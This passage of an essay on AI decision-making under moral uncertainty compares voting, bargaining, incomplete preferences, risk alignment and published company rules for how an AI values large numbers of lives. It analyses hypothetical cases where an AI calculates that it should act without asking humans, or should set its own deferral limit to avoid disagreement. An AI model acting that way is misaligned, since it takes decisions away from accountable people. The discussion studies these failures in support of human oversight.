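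Makins would base each option's value under a theory on the agent's own desires, by having the agent ask "how much do I desire this option, supposing this theory is true?" Someone might answer that even if every life counts equally, they wouldn't want 10 billion rescues ten thousand times as much as a million. This could prevent swamping, but a preference learner would have to get the answers from people, whose desires barely respond to large numbers, and that would bring back the flat offers the learner was trying to interpret.

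### Voting and bargaining

An AI could avoid the question of scale by using only the order in which each hypothesis ranks the options. Under the Borda rule, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, weighted by the credence in each hypothesis. Here are the scores for an AI with 60 percent credence in the cap and 40 percent in linear value, with a third option added to the earlier choice:

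| Option | Capped value | Linear value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives for certain | 1,000,000 | 1 million | 0.4 |
| 99% chance of 50 million | 990,000 | 49.5 million | 0 |
| 1% chance of 10 billion | 10,000 | 100 million | −0.4 |

The middle option looks like an excellent compromise, since it gives up only 1 percent of the value under the capped hypothesis and is almost fifty times as good as the certain rescue under the linear one. But it can never win outright under the Borda rule, because the hypotheses rank the three options in opposite orders and the middle one therefore scores zero whatever the credences are. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule only for theories that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another.

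Acting on whichever hypothesis has the highest credence also prevents swamping. Greaves and Ord object that the result depends on how one divides up the theories. If a learner has 99 percent credence that value is capped and 1 percent that it is linear, it acts on the cap. But if it splits the 99 percent evenly among 200 possible caps, each gets just under 0.5 percent, and the learner acts on the linear hypothesis instead.

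Bargaining does better with the middle option. In John Nash's bargaining solution, the AI measures each option's gain over a fallback under each hypothesis, raises each gain to the power of its credence in that hypothesis, and multiplies the results. Changing the units of either utility function multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. If the fallback is saving nobody, the 99 percent chance of 50 million lives wins. It still wins when credence in the cap rises to 99 percent, unless the long shot's prize is more than about 10^207 lives.

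Bargaining escapes the proof by giving up expected utility, but its weak point is the fallback, which is what the AI will do if no bargain is reached. If the fallback is the certain rescue, both other options are losses under the capped hypothesis, so no bargain is possible. Whoever chooses the fallback can therefore decide the result. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is sceptical of all such schemes, including a "parliament" of theories, and argues that each contains some version of the exchange-rate problem.

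### Preferences with gaps

Eckersley argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single utility function. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of very plausible principles. Eckersley takes these results as evidence that the right ranking is uncertain, and suggests two ways to build that uncertainty into the AI.

The simpler one is to let some options be incomparable. The AI would prefer one rescue to another only when the capped and linear hypotheses agree. It would still prefer saving a million people to saving a thousand, but would have no preference between the million and the long shot. Eckersley lists responses the AI might have in such cases, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, but admits that none is ideal.

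Choosing freely between incomparable options can also leave the AI worse off. It might swap a certain rescue of 1,000,001 people for the long shot, then swap the long shot for a certain rescue of 1,000,000. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but one more person dies. To avoid this, the AI would have to remember what it had already given up.

The other way is to attach a probability to each comparison, such as a 70 percent chance that A is better than B. Eckersley proves that when a set of principles forms a cycle of *k* comparisons, at least one of the comparisons must have a probability of 1/*k* or more of being wrong. The devil's 50,000 trades, together with the judgment that the first ticket beats the last, form a cycle of 50,001. An AI could therefore be 99.998 percent confident in each judgment without contradiction. This describes most people's reaction to the trades rather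 well, but an AI that accepts each trade because it is very probably an improvement will still accept them all.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows why learners should also expect people to find some options incomparable. Developers usually make people pick one of two answers. Someone who can't compare the options may pick differently on different days, and will look irrational to the learner. A Bradley-Terry model would assign the options equal value if the choices split evenly. A better survey would let people say that they can't compare the options, then improve one option slightly and ask again. If the certain rescue saved another ten people, someone who had valued the options equally should now choose it every time, while someone who couldn't compare them might still be unable to.

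### Asking before acting

Asking a human looks like the obvious solution to the original choice between a million lives for certain and the long shot. If the human knows which hypothesis is right, there is a 99 percent chance that the answer leads to a rescue worth 1 million and a 1 percent chance of a gamble worth 100 million. The expected value of asking is then 1.99 million, almost twice what the AI expects from acting immediately.

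But the AI may expect the human to choose the certain rescue whichever hypothesis is right, because people respond weakly to large numbers. Asking then has an expected value of 1,000,000, slightly less than the long shot's 1,009,900. If the prize were a trillion lives, the long shot's expected value would be about 100 million, and asking would seem to lose 99 percent of it. An AI that averages the hypotheses is therefore least willing to ask when the stakes are highest, which is where the hypotheses differ most.

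Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a human who can switch it off. They prove that if the human is rational, the robot always stays under supervision. If the human makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. The example with the trillion lives shows that modelling this uncertainty isn't enough, because the AI there is uncertain about what people want and still prefers not to ask.

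Developers would do better to make asking a fixed rule than to let the AI calculate whether asking is worthwhile. Benavoli and colleagues propose a similar rule for shutdown, in which the AI first compares options by whether they respect a shutdown instruction and considers task performance only to break ties. No finite amount of success at the task can then outweigh the instruction. A rule of asking first could have the same priority over any number of lives.

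Such strict priority can itself be fanatical. If the AI applies it to probabilities, it might let thousands of people die to reduce its chance of accidentally disobeying from one in a trillion to one in two trillion. The rule should probably forbid only knowingly acting without permission, and leave the risk of accidental disobedience to ordinary judgment.

### Counting linearly up to a limit

A more practical policy than asking humans about every rescue, which would make the AI useless, is to value lives almost in proportion to their number over ordinary ranges and defer to humans beyond them.

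If the limit is a million lives, the AI can decide on its own that a fund that saves 100,000 people is better than an equally expensive one that saves 1,000, and that one large rescue is better than five smaller ones that save half as many people in total. The linear and capped hypotheses agree about these cases, and a hypothesis that values lives by the square root of the whole world's population very nearly agrees with them. The policy does reject some hypotheses, such as the curve n/(n + 1,000) applied to each rescue, which is far from linear well below the limit. The flat survey offers could support a curve like that, so a developer who adopts the policy is relying on the moral arguments for linearity over ordinary ranges.

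The limit on numbers doesn't determine how much risk the AI should take. An AI that counts lives linearly and maximises expected value will still give up 1,000 certain rescues for a 2 percent chance of saving 100,000 people. An emergency service might reasonably also require the AI to ask before it abandons a certain rescue for a gamble that will probably fail.

Almost any action has some tiny chance of affecting an astronomical number of future people, so an AI that deferred whenever such an effect was possible would defer constantly. For routine decisions, it would have to ignore such remote effects. The limit should also apply to a whole plan, or to all copies of the AI together, because otherwise the AI or its copies could make a thousand decisions about 900,000 lives each without deferring.

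The AI can't infer the limit from people's choices, because it can't tell from those choices which hypothesis is right. If the AI set the limit, it would also have a reason to put the limit wherever it expected people to disagree with it. The people accountable for the decisions should set the limit, such as a health ministry for vaccines or a donor for their own gifts. They should also choose in advance what the AI does if a disaster crosses the limit and nobody answers in time. Their judgment about enormous numbers may be no better than anyone else's, but they can spend months discussing and revising it, which they can't do during an earthquake.

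A single curve could do some of this without the AI deferring. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill note that the exponential curve with a scale of a million is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small. An AI that valued its own wealth this way would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. An AI that used this curve for lives would never need to ask, but it would be timid about enormous rescues and wouldn't tell anyone that this choice was controversial.

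### Whether to copy the user's attitude to risk

Even if everyone agreed on the curve, people would differ in how much risk they accept. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two hypothetical people, Nate and Kate, choosing a restaurant. Both value dinner at a fashionable new place more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the new place. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

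Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good outcomes, and its developers fix or tightly limit how much risk it takes. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare these models to human professions, where a personal assistant mostly follows the client's wishes but a lawyer must also follow professional rules.

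The proxy model suits decisions about Kate's dinner and probably her savings, since she bears the consequences. It is much harder to justify when she directs an AI that allocates ambulances, because the patients haven't agreed to share her caution or Nate's boldness. The tool model seems better there, with limits that the public can inspect. Donations fall between the two. Donors may choose their own causes, but if an AI copies each donor's caution separately, the donors together may save fewer people than any of them would want.

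Copying people's attitudes to risk is also difficult in practice. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices in hypothetical gambles don't predict their actual choices, and that different ways of measuring these attitudes give inconsistent results. They also warn that a reckless AI could expose its developer to legal liability, or leave nobody accountable for the harm it causes.

An AI can treat risks to its own resources differently from risks it takes on a user's behalf. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own wealth but whose bonuses encourage them to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's. They suggest that developers could pay a cautious AI in a similar way.

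Recent training experiments suggest that keeping these attitudes apart will require care. Dhoot and colleagues found that their models carried some caution about their own resources over to lives and users' money. They also tested whether models could divide a budget freely instead of picking from a menu. Models trained on menus of gambles often answered in their old format and put the whole budget on the risky option, which a developer who tested only on menus would have missed. Describing the desired character in statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than giving the model procedures to follow, but the training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

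Models may be better at recognising the right degree of caution than at choosing it. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model that scored suitably cautious reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6 percent of comparisons. Their models' own choices were much less reliable when the stakes were enormous. A reward model like this might help decide which of an AI's plans a human should review. But it was trained on decisions about an AI's own resources, so someone would first have to define suitable caution for decisions about lives.

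### Published rules on drastic action

AI companies have partly avoided the choice of curve by restricting what their models may do with surprising moral conclusions. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to keep a very strong default towards conventional behaviour. Claude should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing that reasoning seems. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to pursue only goals that come from legitimate instructions, and not to act as enforcers of morality.

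Under either rule, an AI that calculated that it should abandon a million people for a 1 percent chance of saving 10 billion could explain the calculation but shouldn't act on it alone. These rules protect much better against fanatical objectives than against timid ones. Scope insensitivity is conventional, so an AI that gave 200,000 birds hardly more weight than 2,000 would not seem to be acting drastically.
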